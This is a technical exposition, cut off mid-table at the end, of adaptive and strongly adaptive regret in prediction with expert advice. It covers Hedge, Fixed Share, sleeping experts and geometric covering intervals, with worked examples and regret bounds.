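# Adaptive regret in prediction with expert advice: guarantees on every interval and what they cost

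## What goes wrong when the best expert changes?

Prediction with expert advice is a problem in online learning, the part of machine learning in which an algorithm makes predictions one at a time and sees each outcome before making the next prediction. In every round, a forecaster receives advice from several experts and decides how much weight to give each. An expert is any source of predictions whose loss the forecaster can observe each round, such as a person, a statistical model, a stock or another learning algorithm. The theory assumes nothing about where the outcomes come from, and an adversary may even choose them. No forecaster can guarantee a small loss under those conditions, so the theory instead guarantees that, over the whole sequence, the forecaster's total loss will exceed that of the best single expert by only a small amount.

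Matching the best single expert is useful if one expert is good throughout. If different experts are good at different times, even the best single expert may be poor, and a forecaster can match it while doing badly for long stretches. Adaptive regret is a stricter standard that requires the forecaster to do nearly as well on every interval of rounds as the best expert for that interval.

### The protocol and static regret

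Let there be $K$ experts and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the forecaster chooses weights $w_{t,1},\dots,w_{t,K}$, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Then the losses $\ell_{t,1},\dots,\ell_{t,K}$ of all the experts become visible, each a number between 0 and 1, and the forecaster incurs the weighted average

$$h_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{t,k}\,\ell_{t,k}.$$

*Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (Neuteboom, 2020) illustrates the losses with weather forecasting. Each expert gives a probability of rain, the outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and the loss is the distance between the two. If the forecaster follows one expert drawn at random, using the weights as probabilities, $h_t$ is the forecaster's expected loss.

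The forecaster needs to spread its weight over the experts or draw one at random. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) gives the standard argument. Suppose the forecaster must commit to one of two experts each round, and an adversary who can foresee the choice gives that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. After $T$ rounds the forecaster's total loss is $T$, but one of the experts has a total loss of at most $T/2$, so the forecaster trails that expert by at least $T/2$ whatever rule it uses. If the forecaster draws at random, an adversary who knows the weights but not the outcome of the draw can't reliably give the loss to the chosen expert.

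Static regret is the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best single expert:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t-\min_k L_{T,k},\qquad L_{T,k}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,k}.$$

A forecaster does well by this measure if $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, because its average excess loss per round then shrinks to zero.

### Hedge and its guarantee

Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1997, is the basic forecaster for this problem. It weights each expert by the exponential of minus a learning rate $\eta$ times that expert's past loss:

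$$w_{t,k}=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1,k}}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\eta L_{t-1,j}}}.$$

The weights start equal. After each round, Hedge multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\ell_{t,k}}$ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With $\eta=0$ the weights never change. With a very large $\eta$, Hedge turns into Follow-the-Leader, which puts all the weight on the expert with the smallest loss so far. It is easy to make Follow-the-Leader do badly. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) give an example with two experts, whose losses are ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, continuing in the same pattern. From the second round on, the leader changes every round and each new leader immediately has a loss of 1, so the regret is about $T/2$.

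The guarantee for Hedge has a short proof, which de Rooij and colleagues set out in two parts. It compares $h_t$ with a slightly smaller quantity, the mix loss at learning rate $\eta$:

$$m_t=-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_k w_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\ell_{t,k}}.$$

The sum inside the logarithm is the factor by which the total unscaled weight shrinks in round $t$. Multiplying these factors over all rounds leaves only the start and the end, so the mix losses add up to

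$$\sum_{t=1}^T m_t=-\frac1\eta\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_k e^{-\eta L_{T,k}}\Big)\le \min_k L_{T,k}+\frac{\ln K}{\eta}.$$

The inequality comes from dropping every term of the sum except the best expert's. The other part of the proof bounds the gap between $h_t$ and $m_t$. For losses in $[0,1]$, Hoeffding's inequality puts that gap at no more than $\eta/8$ per round. Together,

$$R_T\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

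A small learning rate makes the $\ln K$ term large and a large one makes the $T$ term large. The choice $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$ makes them equal and gives

$$R_T\le\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln K}.$$

For two experts and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 18.6. For a thousand experts it is 59, because it depends on the number of experts only through the logarithm. The tuning requires knowing $T$. If $T$ is unknown, the forecaster can guess a length and restart with double the guess each time the sequence runs past it, which worsens the bound by a constant factor.

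No forecaster can improve on Hedge's worst-case static regret by more than a constant factor. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) contains a lower bound that shows where the square root comes from. If the losses are random and the best expert's mean loss is lower than everyone else's by a gap $\Delta$, then any algorithm must have regret of order $(\ln K)/\Delta$ on some such problem. With a gap of about $\sqrt{(\ln K)/T}$, which is hard to detect in $T$ rounds, this becomes $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

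### Two experts who change places

In an example with $K=2$ experts and $T=1{,}000$ rounds, expert A has loss 0 in each of the first 500 rounds and loss 1 in each of the last 500. Expert B has the opposite losses. Tuned Hedge uses a learning rate of $\sqrt{8\ln 2/1000}$, about 0.074. Its weights depend only on B's total past loss minus A's, so a few rounds are enough to show how the whole run goes.

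| Round | B's past loss minus A's | Weight on A | Weight on B | Hedge's loss this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 51 | 50 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 101 | 100 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 501 | 500 | almost exactly 1 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ | almost exactly 1 |
| 901 | 100 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 | 0.9994 |
| 951 | 50 | 0.976 | 0.024 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.519 | 0.481 | 0.519 |

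In the first half, Hedge concentrates its weight on A within a few dozen rounds and loses 9.6 in total. Then the experts swap. At round 501 the weight on B is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷, and each round of the second half multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by only $e^{0.074}$, about 1.08, so the effect of the first 500 rounds takes another 500 to undo. B does not hold 1% of the weight until round 940, and its weight equals A's only after the last round. Hedge loses 490.9 in the second half, while B loses nothing.

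Hedge's static regret is still only 0.5, well within the guarantee of 18.6, because each expert finishes with a total loss of 500 and Hedge finishes with 500.5. Compared with A, Hedge loses 9.6 more in the first half and 9.1 less in the second, so the differences nearly cancel. Comparing Hedge with a single expert hides the failure because, over the full 1,000 rounds, both experts do no better than random guessing. A forecaster that followed A in the first half and B in the second would have had zero loss.

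No other constant learning rate would fix this problem for Hedge. A has the smaller past loss at the start of every round in the second half, so for any $\eta$ the weight on A never drops below one half there, and Hedge loses at least 250 over those rounds. Meanwhile, the static regret equals $\tfrac12-1/(1+e^{500\eta})$, which is at most 0.5 for every $\eta$. A new copy of Hedge that started at round 501 with equal weights and the original learning rate would lose only 9.6 in the second half, the same as the original lost in the first.

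The proof of the static bound also locates the trouble. Run the same argument from round $a$ to round $b$ instead of from 1 to $T$. The only change is that expert $k$ enters with weight $w_{a,k}$ where it used to enter with weight $1/K$, and the loss of Hedge over those rounds minus the loss of expert $k$ is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{1}{w_{a,k}}+\frac{\eta\,(b-a+1)}{8}.$$

When $a=1$, the first term is the usual $(\ln K)/\eta$. For B at round 501 it is 500, as large as the number of rounds left, so the bound is useless. The term grows in proportion to an expert's past losses, so it is large when an expert starts a good period after a long bad one. Fixed Share, a variant of Hedge that redistributes a little weight among the experts each round, limits this term.

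The same problem arises with algorithms other than Hedge and with a continuous range of choices. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) describes a version in which the forecaster plays a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the loss is $(x-1)^2$ for the first half of the game and $(x+1)^2$ for the second. (These losses go up to 4, but the scale doesn't affect the argument.) Follow-the-Leader plays the average of the best points so far and has static regret of order $\ln T$, much smaller than $\sqrt T$. But during the second half, the average moves only from 1 to 0, which is the best single point over the whole game. The best point for the second half is −1, with loss 0, while the forecaster's loss per round falls gradually from about 4 to 1, for a total of about $T$. The low static regret doesn't prevent this loss and may even contribute to it,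 since the more firmly an algorithm settles on the best point overall, the longer it takes to leave it.

### Regret on intervals

The remedy is to change what the forecaster has to guarantee. For an interval $I=[a,b]$ of rounds, with length $|I|=b-a+1$, interval regret is

$$R_I=\sum_{t\in I}h_t-\min_k\sum_{t\in I}\ell_{t,k}.$$

Interval regret takes the minimum over experts separately for each interval, so the comparison expert can differ between intervals. Adaptive regret is the largest interval regret, $\max_I R_I$, over all intervals within the $T$ rounds. In the example with A and B, Hedge has static regret 0.5 but adaptive regret 491, attained on the second half.

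If the forecaster were told in advance when the best expert would change, it could restart Hedge at each change. A guarantee on all intervals simultaneously does not require this information, because it covers the intervals between changes wherever they fall. It also implies good performance against a sequence of experts with a few changes, a comparison called switching regret.

An interval $I$ taken alone is an expert problem with $|I|$ rounds, so the lower bound for static regret applies with $|I|$ in place of $T$, and no algorithm can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{|I|\ln K}$ on it. Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, call an algorithm strongly adaptive if, for every length $\tau$, its largest regret over intervals of that length is within a polylogarithmic factor (a fixed power of $\ln T$) of the best that any algorithm could guarantee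 on $\tau$ rounds. In the experts problem, an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{|I|(\ln K+\ln T)}$ on every interval would be strongly adaptive. Plain adaptivity is weaker, requiring only that the largest regret over all intervals be within such a factor of the best possible static regret, which is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$.

In the example of A and B, the weaker property would be enough. The second half contains 500 of the 1,000 rounds, and a regret near $\sqrt{T}$ there would be far below 491. The difference matters when the stretches between changes are short compared with the whole game.

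Suppose a forecaster faces ten experts for a million rounds and has the best adaptive regret one could hope for, $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$, which is 1,073. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so regret on an interval can't exceed its length, and a bound of 1,073 rules out nothing on an interval of 1,000 rounds. The forecaster might be completely wrong in all 1,000 rounds while some expert is right in all of them. The guarantee on longer intervals limits how often this can happen, but it still allows steady losses. Suppose two of the experts swap places every 1,000 rounds, one always right and the other always wrong, while the remaining eight are wrong throughout. A forecaster that kept half its weight on each of the two would have regret of at most 500 on every interval, well within its guarantee. It would still lose 500,000 over the whole game, while a forecaster that always followed the better expert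 would lose nothing.

| Interval length | Largest conceivable regret | Bound that depends on $T$ | Same bound with the interval's length in place of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1,073 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,073 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,073 | 107 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,073 | 1,073 |

The last column is an ideal, since the regret bounds of strongly adaptive algorithms include an additional logarithmic factor. Even so, the difference at 10,000 rounds is large. Before that factor is included, the average excess loss per round is about 0.11 in one case and 0.011 in the other.

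The limitation in the third column comes from the definition of adaptive regret, not from weak algorithms. The whole game $[1,T]$ is itself one of the intervals, so adaptive regret is never smaller than static regret, and no forecaster can push the maximum below order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. Any bound on the maximum is therefore uninformative for intervals shorter than about $\sqrt{T}$. Orabona makes this criticism of the measure, as do Daniely and colleagues, who add that in routing, paging and the promotion of news headlines, people want good performance on very short intervals. A bound that depends on $|I|$ is also uninformative on some intervals, but only on much shorter ones. If the regret is at most $\sqrt{|I|\ln T}$, the guarantee is empty only for intervals shorter than $\ln T$, which is about 14 for a million rounds. A constant factor in front of the bound multiplies this threshold by the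 square of the constant.

The objection is weaker when static regret is already logarithmic. Hazan and Seshadhri obtain adaptive regret of order $(\ln T)^2$ for exp-concave losses, a class of strongly curved losses that includes the logarithmic loss of portfolio selection. A bound of this size on the maximum regret over all intervals is informative even for quite short intervals, and Daniely and colleagues note that the algorithm is strongly adaptive by their definition. The same does not hold for the general losses in $[0,1]$ that Hedge handles.

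### Where the idea came from

The first guarantee of this kind predates Hedge. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (1992; journal version 1994), Littlestone and Warmuth study yes-or-no predictions and count mistakes. In one variant of their method, an expert's weight stops shrinking once it is below a fixed fraction of the average weight. They prove that in every segment of the sequence, this variant makes at most a constant times $(\ln K+m)$ mistakes, where $m$ is the number made by the segment's best expert. The algorithm needs no information about where the segments begin. The constant is always greater than 2, so this is not a regret bound. If the best expert errs in a tenth of the rounds, for example, the bound allows the algorithm to err in more than a fifth.

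In *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, Hazan and Seshadhri (2007) observed that existing regret-minimising algorithms converge to the average of the locally best solutions, and proposed a measure that rewards finding the local ones. Their 2009 conference paper defines adaptive regret as the maximum regret over contiguous intervals, for online convex optimisation, in which the forecaster chooses a point from a convex set. Daniely and colleagues introduced the term "strongly adaptive" in 2015, and a general way to convert ordinary low-regret algorithms into strongly adaptive ones.

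Papers use the term "adaptive regret" in different ways. *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016), which credits the notion to Littlestone and Warmuth, uses it for the regret on each separate interval, as a function of both endpoints. It avoids taking a maximum over intervals because exactly matching upper and lower bounds depend on an interval's position as well as its length. Orabona therefore dates the strongly adaptive idea to the 2012 version of this work and regards the 2015 definition as a reinvention under a better name. So a theorem about "adaptive regret" may bound the regret on every interval at that interval's own scale or only on the worst interval, and these guarantees are very different for short intervals.

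## Can Hedge simply be made to forget?

The simplest way to help Hedge recover after a change is to keep every weight above some minimum. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, did this by adding one step to each round, which gives the forecaster called Fixed Share. For one kind of loss, no forecaster can improve on it. For the bounded losses of the previous section, it works well only on intervals of roughly one length, which the user must choose in advance.

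Each round begins with Hedge's usual update, which turns the weight $w_{t,k}$ into $\hat w_{t,k}$. Every expert then gives away a fraction $\alpha$ of its weight, in equal parts to the other $K-1$ experts:

$$w_{t+1,k}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat w_{t,k}+\frac{\alpha}{K-1}\,(1-\hat w_{t,k}).$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is the switching rate, and setting $\alpha=0$ gives Hedge. When $0<\alpha\le(K-1)/K$, no weight can fall below $\alpha/(K-1)$, however bad the expert's record. The method keeps one weight per expert and updates each in constant time per round, so it is about as fast as Hedge. Fixed Share is equivalent to exponential weighting over all possible sequences of experts, with a prior under which the best expert changes from one round to the next with probability $\alpha$.

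Suppose we add a switching rate of 1/1000 to Hedge in the example where A and B change places halfway through 1,000 rounds, and keep the learning rate at 0.074. At round 501, B has a weight of 0.014, compared with $7\times10^{-17}$ under Hedge. B's weight overtakes A's after about 49 rounds, and Fixed Share loses about 56 in the second half, compared with 491 for Hedge. Its loss in the first half is slightly higher, at 16 instead of 9.6, because more than 1% of the weight stays on B the whole time.

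### Mix loss

We can compute the extra loss from forgetting exactly if the forecaster incurs the mix loss $m_t$ at learning rate 1 instead of the weighted average $h_t$. The experts' losses can then be any numbers, even infinite ones. Some real problems have this form. If $\ell_{t,k}$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that expert $k$ gave to the observed outcome, then $m_t$ is minus the logarithm of the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If $\ell_{t,k}$ is minus the log return of stock $k$, then $m_t$ is minus the log return of a portfolio with those weights.

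For Hedge with learning rate 1, the telescoping argument from the static case gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}m_t-L_{T,k}\le \ln K$$

for every expert $k$. The bound has no term in $T$, because the forecaster no longer pays the gap between $h_t$ and $m_t$. It is also the best possible. As Adamskiy and colleagues point out, some expert has a weight of at most $1/K$ in the first round, and if all the others have infinite loss, the forecaster's regret is already $\ln K$.

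### Experts who are sometimes absent

This bound can be extended to every interval by using experts who do not always give advice. Freund, Schapire and colleagues showed how to combine such experts in *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997). One of their examples is sorting news articles into categories, with an expert for each word who gives an opinion only on articles that contain the word. There may be $10^5$ such experts, and in any given round nearly all of them are asleep, meaning that they give no advice.

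The difficulty is what loss to give a sleeping expert. Zero would reward absence, and any fixed penalty would be arbitrary. The solution is to charge it the forecaster's own loss for that round. This looks circular, since the forecaster's loss depends on the losses of all the experts, but the circle closes. Let $W$ be the total weight of the experts who are awake. Then

$$e^{-m_t}=\sum_{k\ \text{awake}}w_{t,k}\,e^{-\ell_{t,k}}+(1-W)\,e^{-m_t}
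\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
e^{-m_t}=\frac1W\sum_{k\ \text{awake}}w_{t,k}\,e^{-\ell_{t,k}}.$$

The right-hand side is the mix loss of a forecaster that ignores the sleeping experts and rescales the other weights to sum to 1. Kalnishkan's *Sleeping Experts in On-line Prediction* (2014) sets out this cancellation line by line, following an argument by Chernov and Vovk. Exponential weighting multiplies each weight by $e^{m_t-\ell_{t,k}}$, and the exponent is zero for a sleeping expert, so its weight does not change.

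The static bound applies to this game as to any other. In the rounds when expert $k$ sleeps, it and the forecaster have the same loss, so those rounds drop out of the difference:

$$\sum_{t:\,k\ \text{awake}}(m_t-\ell_{t,k})\le\ln\frac{1}{\text{initial weight of }k}.$$

An expert can therefore join mid-game without special treatment. It arrives with the weight it would have had if it had been present from the start and had matched the forecaster's loss in every round until then.

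### One virtual expert for every start time

Suppose now that all $K$ experts are always awake, as in the original problem, and invent some sleeping ones. For each real expert $k$ and each round $s$, create a virtual expert who sleeps until round $s$ and copies $k$ from then on. The forecaster's regret against $k$ on the interval $[a,b]$ is exactly its regret, over the waking rounds up to $b$, against the virtual expert for $k$ and $a$. Only $Kb$ virtual experts have woken by round $b$. With equal initial weights, the sleeping-expert bound becomes

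$$\sum_{t=a}^{b}(m_t-\ell_{t,k})\le\ln K+\ln b$$

for every interval at once. The forecaster does not need to know $b$ beforehand, since virtual experts who are still asleep have no influence on its weights.

Freund and colleagues had used a larger set, with a virtual expert for every combination of real expert, start and end. Including end times roughly doubles the part of the regret bound that depends on $b$, to a little over $2\ln b$. For 16 experts and an interval ending at round 10,000, their bound is more than 21, compared with 12 for start times alone. The original Fixed Share needs estimates of the length of the game and the number of changes to set $\alpha$. Freund and colleagues' algorithm does not, and neither does the version with start times alone, due to Adamskiy and colleagues.

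Either version seems to need far too many weights. With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, there are 160,000 pairs of expert and start time. But all the virtual experts who are awake and copying $k$ have the same loss in each round, so their weights change by the same factor and the forecaster needs only their sum, $v_{t,k}$. Each new virtual expert enters with a weight of 1, which gives

$$v_{t+1,k}=v_{t,k}\,e^{m_t-\ell_{t,k}}+1.$$

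The sums start at $v_{1,k}=1$, and in round $t$ they always add up to $Kt$. Dividing by the total gives the weights the forecaster uses:

$$w_{t+1,k}=\frac{t}{t+1}\,\hat w_{t,k}+\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac1K.$$

This is Fixed Share again. Before round $t$, every expert puts a fraction $1/t$ of its weight into a pot, which is divided equally among all $K$ experts. Each expert gets back a $K$th of its own contribution, so the switching rate in round $t$ is $\alpha_t=\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac1t$. More generally, if a virtual expert who starts in round $s$ has initial weight $p(s)$, the fraction is $p(t)/(p(1)+\dots+p(t))$.

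### Restarting in every round

A forecaster could also adapt by restarting, but it doesn't know when to restart. Follow the Leading History, the method in Hazan and Seshadhri's *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* (2007), therefore starts a new copy of some base algorithm in every round and keeps all the old copies running. A meta-algorithm weights the copies by the exponential of minus their losses. The new copy in round $t+1$ gets a weight of $1/(t+1)$, and the weights of the older copies shrink by the factor $t/(t+1)$ so that the weights still sum to one.

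If the base algorithm is Hedge and the loss is mix loss, this too is Fixed Share. Let $q_s$ be the weight of the copy that started in round $s$, and $u_{s,k}$ the weight that copy gives to expert $k$. After a round, the meta-algorithm multiplies $q_s$ by $e^{-m} = \sum_j u_{s,j}e^{-\ell_j}$, where $m$ is the copy's mix loss. Inside the copy, Hedge multiplies $u_{s,k}$ by $e^{-\ell_k}$ and divides by the same sum. The sums cancel in the product, so $q_s u_{s,k}$ becomes $q_s u_{s,k}e^{-\ell_k}$. Adding over all copies gives the ordinary Hedge update for expert $k$, and the new copy, whose weights are all $1/K$, contributes the equal shares from the pot.

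An example with two experts and two rounds is enough to compare all three methods. Let expert A have losses 0 and $\ln 2$, and let expert B have losses $\ln 2$ and 0. At the start of round 3, the weights in units of 1/102 are as follows.

| Start round | Copying A | Copying B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Total | 45 | 57 | 102 |

The six inner cells are the weights of the virtual sleeping experts. The row totals are the weights that Follow the Leading History gives to its three copies of Hedge, and the column totals are Fixed Share's weights on A and B. A forecaster needs only the column totals to predict, and computing them takes $O(K)$ time per round.

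Adamskiy and colleagues proved both equivalences, which improved the known guarantees as well as the running time. For mix loss, Hazan and Seshadhri's analysis bounds the regret against the copy that started in round $a$ by $2(\ln a+\ln|I|)$. Adding the copy's own regret of $\ln K$ gives a bound of about 37 for $K=16$ experts and the interval from 5,001 to 10,000. The true worst-case regret is about 12.

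The restart view is still useful because it works with any base algorithm, including those that choose a point from a continuous set. The merging does not extend to every base algorithm, so round $t$ requires $t$ running copies unless the forecaster discards some, as in Hazan and Seshadhri's 2009 version.

### The exact price

A few lines suffice to bound Fixed Share's regret on an interval $[a,b]$ for any sequence of switching rates $\alpha_t\le(K-1)/K$. Since the Hedge step multiplies the weight of expert $k$ by $e^{m_t-\ell_{t,k}}$, the regret in round $t$ is $\ln(\hat w_{t,k}/w_{t,k})$. The sharing step then leaves the expert with at least $(1-\alpha_{t+1})\hat w_{t,k}$. Adding up the rounds, the weights telescope, and what remains is the expert's weight at the start of the interval and the fractions it gave away inside it. The starting weight is at least $\alpha_a/(K-1)$, so

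$$\sum_{t=a}^{b}(m_t-\ell_{t,k})\le\ln\frac{K-1}{\alpha_a}+\sum_{t=a+1}^{b}\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

For $a=1$ the starting weight is $1/K$, so the first term is $\ln K$. Adamskiy and colleagues show that the bound is the exact worst case. Suppose expert $k$ has infinite loss just before the interval, so that its only weight in round $a$ is what the other experts have just transferred to it. If all the other experts have infinite losses inside the interval, expert $k$ has weight $1-\alpha_t$ in every later round of the interval, and the bound holds with equality.

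The formula separates two costs. A small switching rate leaves a newly good expert with little weight to start from, while a large one keeps draining weight from an expert who remains good. The schedule of rates determines which intervals bear the cost:

- With $\alpha_t=1/t$, the regret is $\ln(K-1)+\ln b$ for every $a>1$.
- With $\alpha_t=1/(t\ln t)$, it is at most $\ln(K-1)+\ln a+\ln\ln b$ for $a>2$, so the end of the interval hardly matters.
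- With $\alpha_t=t^{-2}$, it is at most $\ln K+2\ln a+\ln 2$, and the end of the interval does not matter at all.

The table gives the exact worst-case regret for 16 experts on intervals that end at round 10,000. Hedge's static regret over the whole game would be at most 2.8.

| Switching rate | Interval from round 1 | From round 100 | From round 5,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 throughout | 12.8 | 19.5 | 14.6 |
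| $1/t$ | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| $1/(t\ln t)$ | 6.4 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| $t^{-2}$ | 3.5 | 11.9 | 19.7 |

A rate of $1/t$ adds about 9 to the static bound, wherever the interval starts. A rate of $t^{-2}$ adds less than 1 over the whole game but a good deal more on late intervals. Using a different algorithm doesn't avoid this trade-off, because Adamskiy and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, some version of Fixed Share has worst-case regret at least as low on every interval.

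These results extend from mix loss to any mixable loss. A loss is mixable at rate $\eta$ if the forecaster can always combine the experts' predictions into one whose loss is at most the mix loss at that rate. Square loss is an example. The interval bounds then hold after division by $\eta$, which the loss determines, so it needs no tuning. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (2024) uses a decreasing switching rate in the same way for exp-concave losses whose curvature may weaken over time, and also obtains a logarithmic regret bound on each interval.

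### One learning rate, one interval length

Losses in $[0,1]$ with no curvature are different. The forecaster pays the weighted average $h_t$, and the gap between $h_t$ and the mix loss comes back. Running Fixed Share with learning rate $\eta$ and switching rate $1/t$, and adding Hoeffding's $\eta/8$ per round, gives

$$R_I\le\frac{\ln K+\ln b}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,|I|}{8}.$$

The best $\eta$ is $\sqrt{8(\ln K+\ln b)/|I|}$, which depends on the length of the interval. A guarantee on all intervals has to hold for the same weights, and hence for one $\eta$. The next table gives the bound for 16 experts and intervals ending at round 10,000, using the slightly sharper $\ln(K-1)$ for intervals that start after round 1.

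| Learning rate | Tuned for | Bound on 100 rounds | On 1,000 rounds | On 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.098 | 10,000 rounds | 123 | 134 | 245 |
| 0.31 | 1,000 rounds | 42 | 77 | 425 |
| 0.98 | 100 rounds | 24 | 134 | 1,233 |

The regret bound of 123 over 100 rounds is vacuous. Tuning for 100 rounds lowers it to 24 but makes the bound for the whole game five times as large.

An example shows that the problem is not just loose analysis. Suppose one of the 16 experts has loss 0 in each of the first 9,900 rounds while the others have loss 1, and then a different expert has loss 0 in each of the last 100 rounds while the others have loss 1. With a learning rate of 0.098, Fixed Share gives the new best expert a weight of about 0.00007 at the start of those 100 rounds. That weight grows relative to the others' by only about 10% a round, so it takes about 90 rounds to reach one half, and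 Fixed Share's total loss over the last 100 rounds is about 88. With a learning rate of 0.98, it is about 12.

The high learning rate fails on other data. Suppose two experts alternate between losses of 1 and 0, with one wrong whenever the other is right, while the remaining fourteen always have loss 1. Before every second round, the forecaster moves weight towards the expert who is about to be wrong. At a rate of 0.98, this adds about 0.23 to the regret every two rounds, or more than 1,100 over the whole game. At 0.098, it adds a tenth as much.

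Changing the learning rate over time does not help much either. When $T$ is unknown, the usual approach is to shrink $\eta$ roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, which at round $t$ suits an interval of length $t$ but is far too small for a short one. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012), analysed Fixed Share for losses in $[0,1]$, and Luo and Schapire, in *Achieving All with No Parameters* (2015), examined what that analysis implies for intervals. If the forecaster knows the interval's length and the best expert's loss $L$ on it, the regret is of order $\sqrt{L\ln(K|I|)}$. Without that knowledge, the best bound they could derive was of order $\sqrt{b\ln(Kb)}$, where $b$ is the interval's last round, so it depends on when the interval ends and not on its length. This is why Daniely and colleagues class Fixed Share as adaptive only in the weaker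 sense. Follow the Leading History has the same weakness, since for bounded convex losses Hazan and Seshadhri's bound adds a term of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ to the base algorithm's regret, whatever the interval.

One option is to keep the virtual experts and replace the forecaster that weights them. Luo and Schapire's AdaNormalHedge has no learning rate to tune, and *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023) runs it on one sleeping expert for each pair of expert and start time $s$, with initial weights proportional to $1/s^2$. But the weights of virtual experts with different start times then no longer change by a common factor, so they do not merge. The algorithm has to track $Kt$ of them in round $t$, which is 160,000 in round 10,000 with 16 experts.

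Another option is to run Fixed Share at several learning rates. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) uses copies tuned for intervals of length $T$, $T/2$, $T/4$ and so on, and combines them with another algorithm. For 10,000 rounds, fourteen copies cover every scale down to a single round. The combining algorithm still has to solve a smaller version of the original problem, because the best copy depends on the interval and the algorithm must do nearly as well as that copy on both short and long intervals.

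## How can a few running copies cover every interval?

A copy of Hedge that starts in the first round of an interval, with a learning rate tuned to the interval's length, has Hedge's static guarantee on that interval. A forecaster that ran such a copy for every interval and always followed the right one would be strongly adaptive. But the forecaster is not told which copy to follow, and it would need about 50 million copies for a game of 10,000 rounds.

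A meta-algorithm chooses among the running copies by treating them as its experts. The number of copies can fall to about a dozen because each interval only needs to split into a few pieces that each have their own copy.

### Splitting the regret

Let $J$ be an interval with its own copy of some base algorithm that runs from the first round of $J$ through the last. Write $h_t^J$ for the copy's loss in round $t$. The meta-algorithm gives each running copy a weight $q_{t,J}$, and the forecaster's weight on each expert is the average of the copies' weights on that expert, weighted by $q_{t,J}$. The forecaster's loss is therefore the same weighted average of the copies' losses, $h_t=\sum_J q_{t,J}\,h_t^J$.

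Now take any interval $I$ that splits into pieces $J_1,\dots,J_m$, each with its own copy. The forecaster's regret to expert $k$ on $I$ is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t\in I}(h_t-\ell_{t,k})
&=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t\in J_i}(h_t-\ell_{t,k})\\
&=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t\in J_i}\big(h_t-h_t^{J_i}+h_t^{J_i}-\ell_{t,k}\big)\\
&=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\underbrace{\sum_{t\in J_i}(h_t-h_t^{J_i})}_{\text{meta-regret on }J_i}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\underbrace{\sum_{t\in J_i}(h_t^{J_i}-\ell_{t,k})}_{\text{base regret on }J_i}.
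\end{aligned}
$$

The first line splits the interval into its pieces, and the next adds and subtracts the loss of each piece's copy. The copy changes from piece to piece, while the expert $k$ stays the same.

The base regret on $J_i$ is an ordinary static regret over a game of $|J_i|$ rounds, because the copy uses no information from earlier rounds. Any static guarantee therefore applies to it unchanged. The meta-regret is the extra loss from not having followed the right copy from the start, and it depends on how the meta-algorithm sets its weights. Jun, Orabona and colleagues (2017), in *Online learning for changing environments using coin betting*, stress that the two regrets add. A proof can therefore treat them separately, and a better meta-algorithm improves the total for every base algorithm.

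### Which intervals get a copy?

The choice of intervals determines how many copies run at once and how many pieces it takes to cover an arbitrary interval. With a copy for every interval, $t(T-t+1)$ copies run in round $t$. Follow the Leading History instead starts one copy in each round, so only $t$ copies run in round $t$. A single copy can serve all intervals with the same start, provided the base algorithm's guarantee holds whenever the interval ends.

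Geometric covering intervals, which Daniely and colleagues introduced for this purpose, reduce the number much further. For each $n=0,1,2,\dots$ the set contains the intervals

$$[\,i\cdot2^n,\ (i+1)\cdot2^n-1\,],\qquad i=1,2,3,\dots$$

| Length | Intervals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … |
| 2 | 2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9, … |
| 4 | 4–7, 8–11, 12–15, 16–19, 20–23, … |
| 8 | 8–15, 16–23, … |
| 16 | 16–31, … |

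For each $n$, the intervals of length $2^n$ lie end to end from round $2^n$ onwards, so round $t$ belongs to exactly one interval of each length up to $t$. Round $t$ therefore has $1+\lfloor\log_2 t\rfloor$ running copies. In round 13, these are the copies for the intervals 13, 12–13, 12–15 and 8–15. The forecaster can start and stop copies without knowing $T$.

| Intervals with a copy | Copies in round $t$ | In round 5,000 of 10,000 | Pieces per interval |
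|---|---|---|---|
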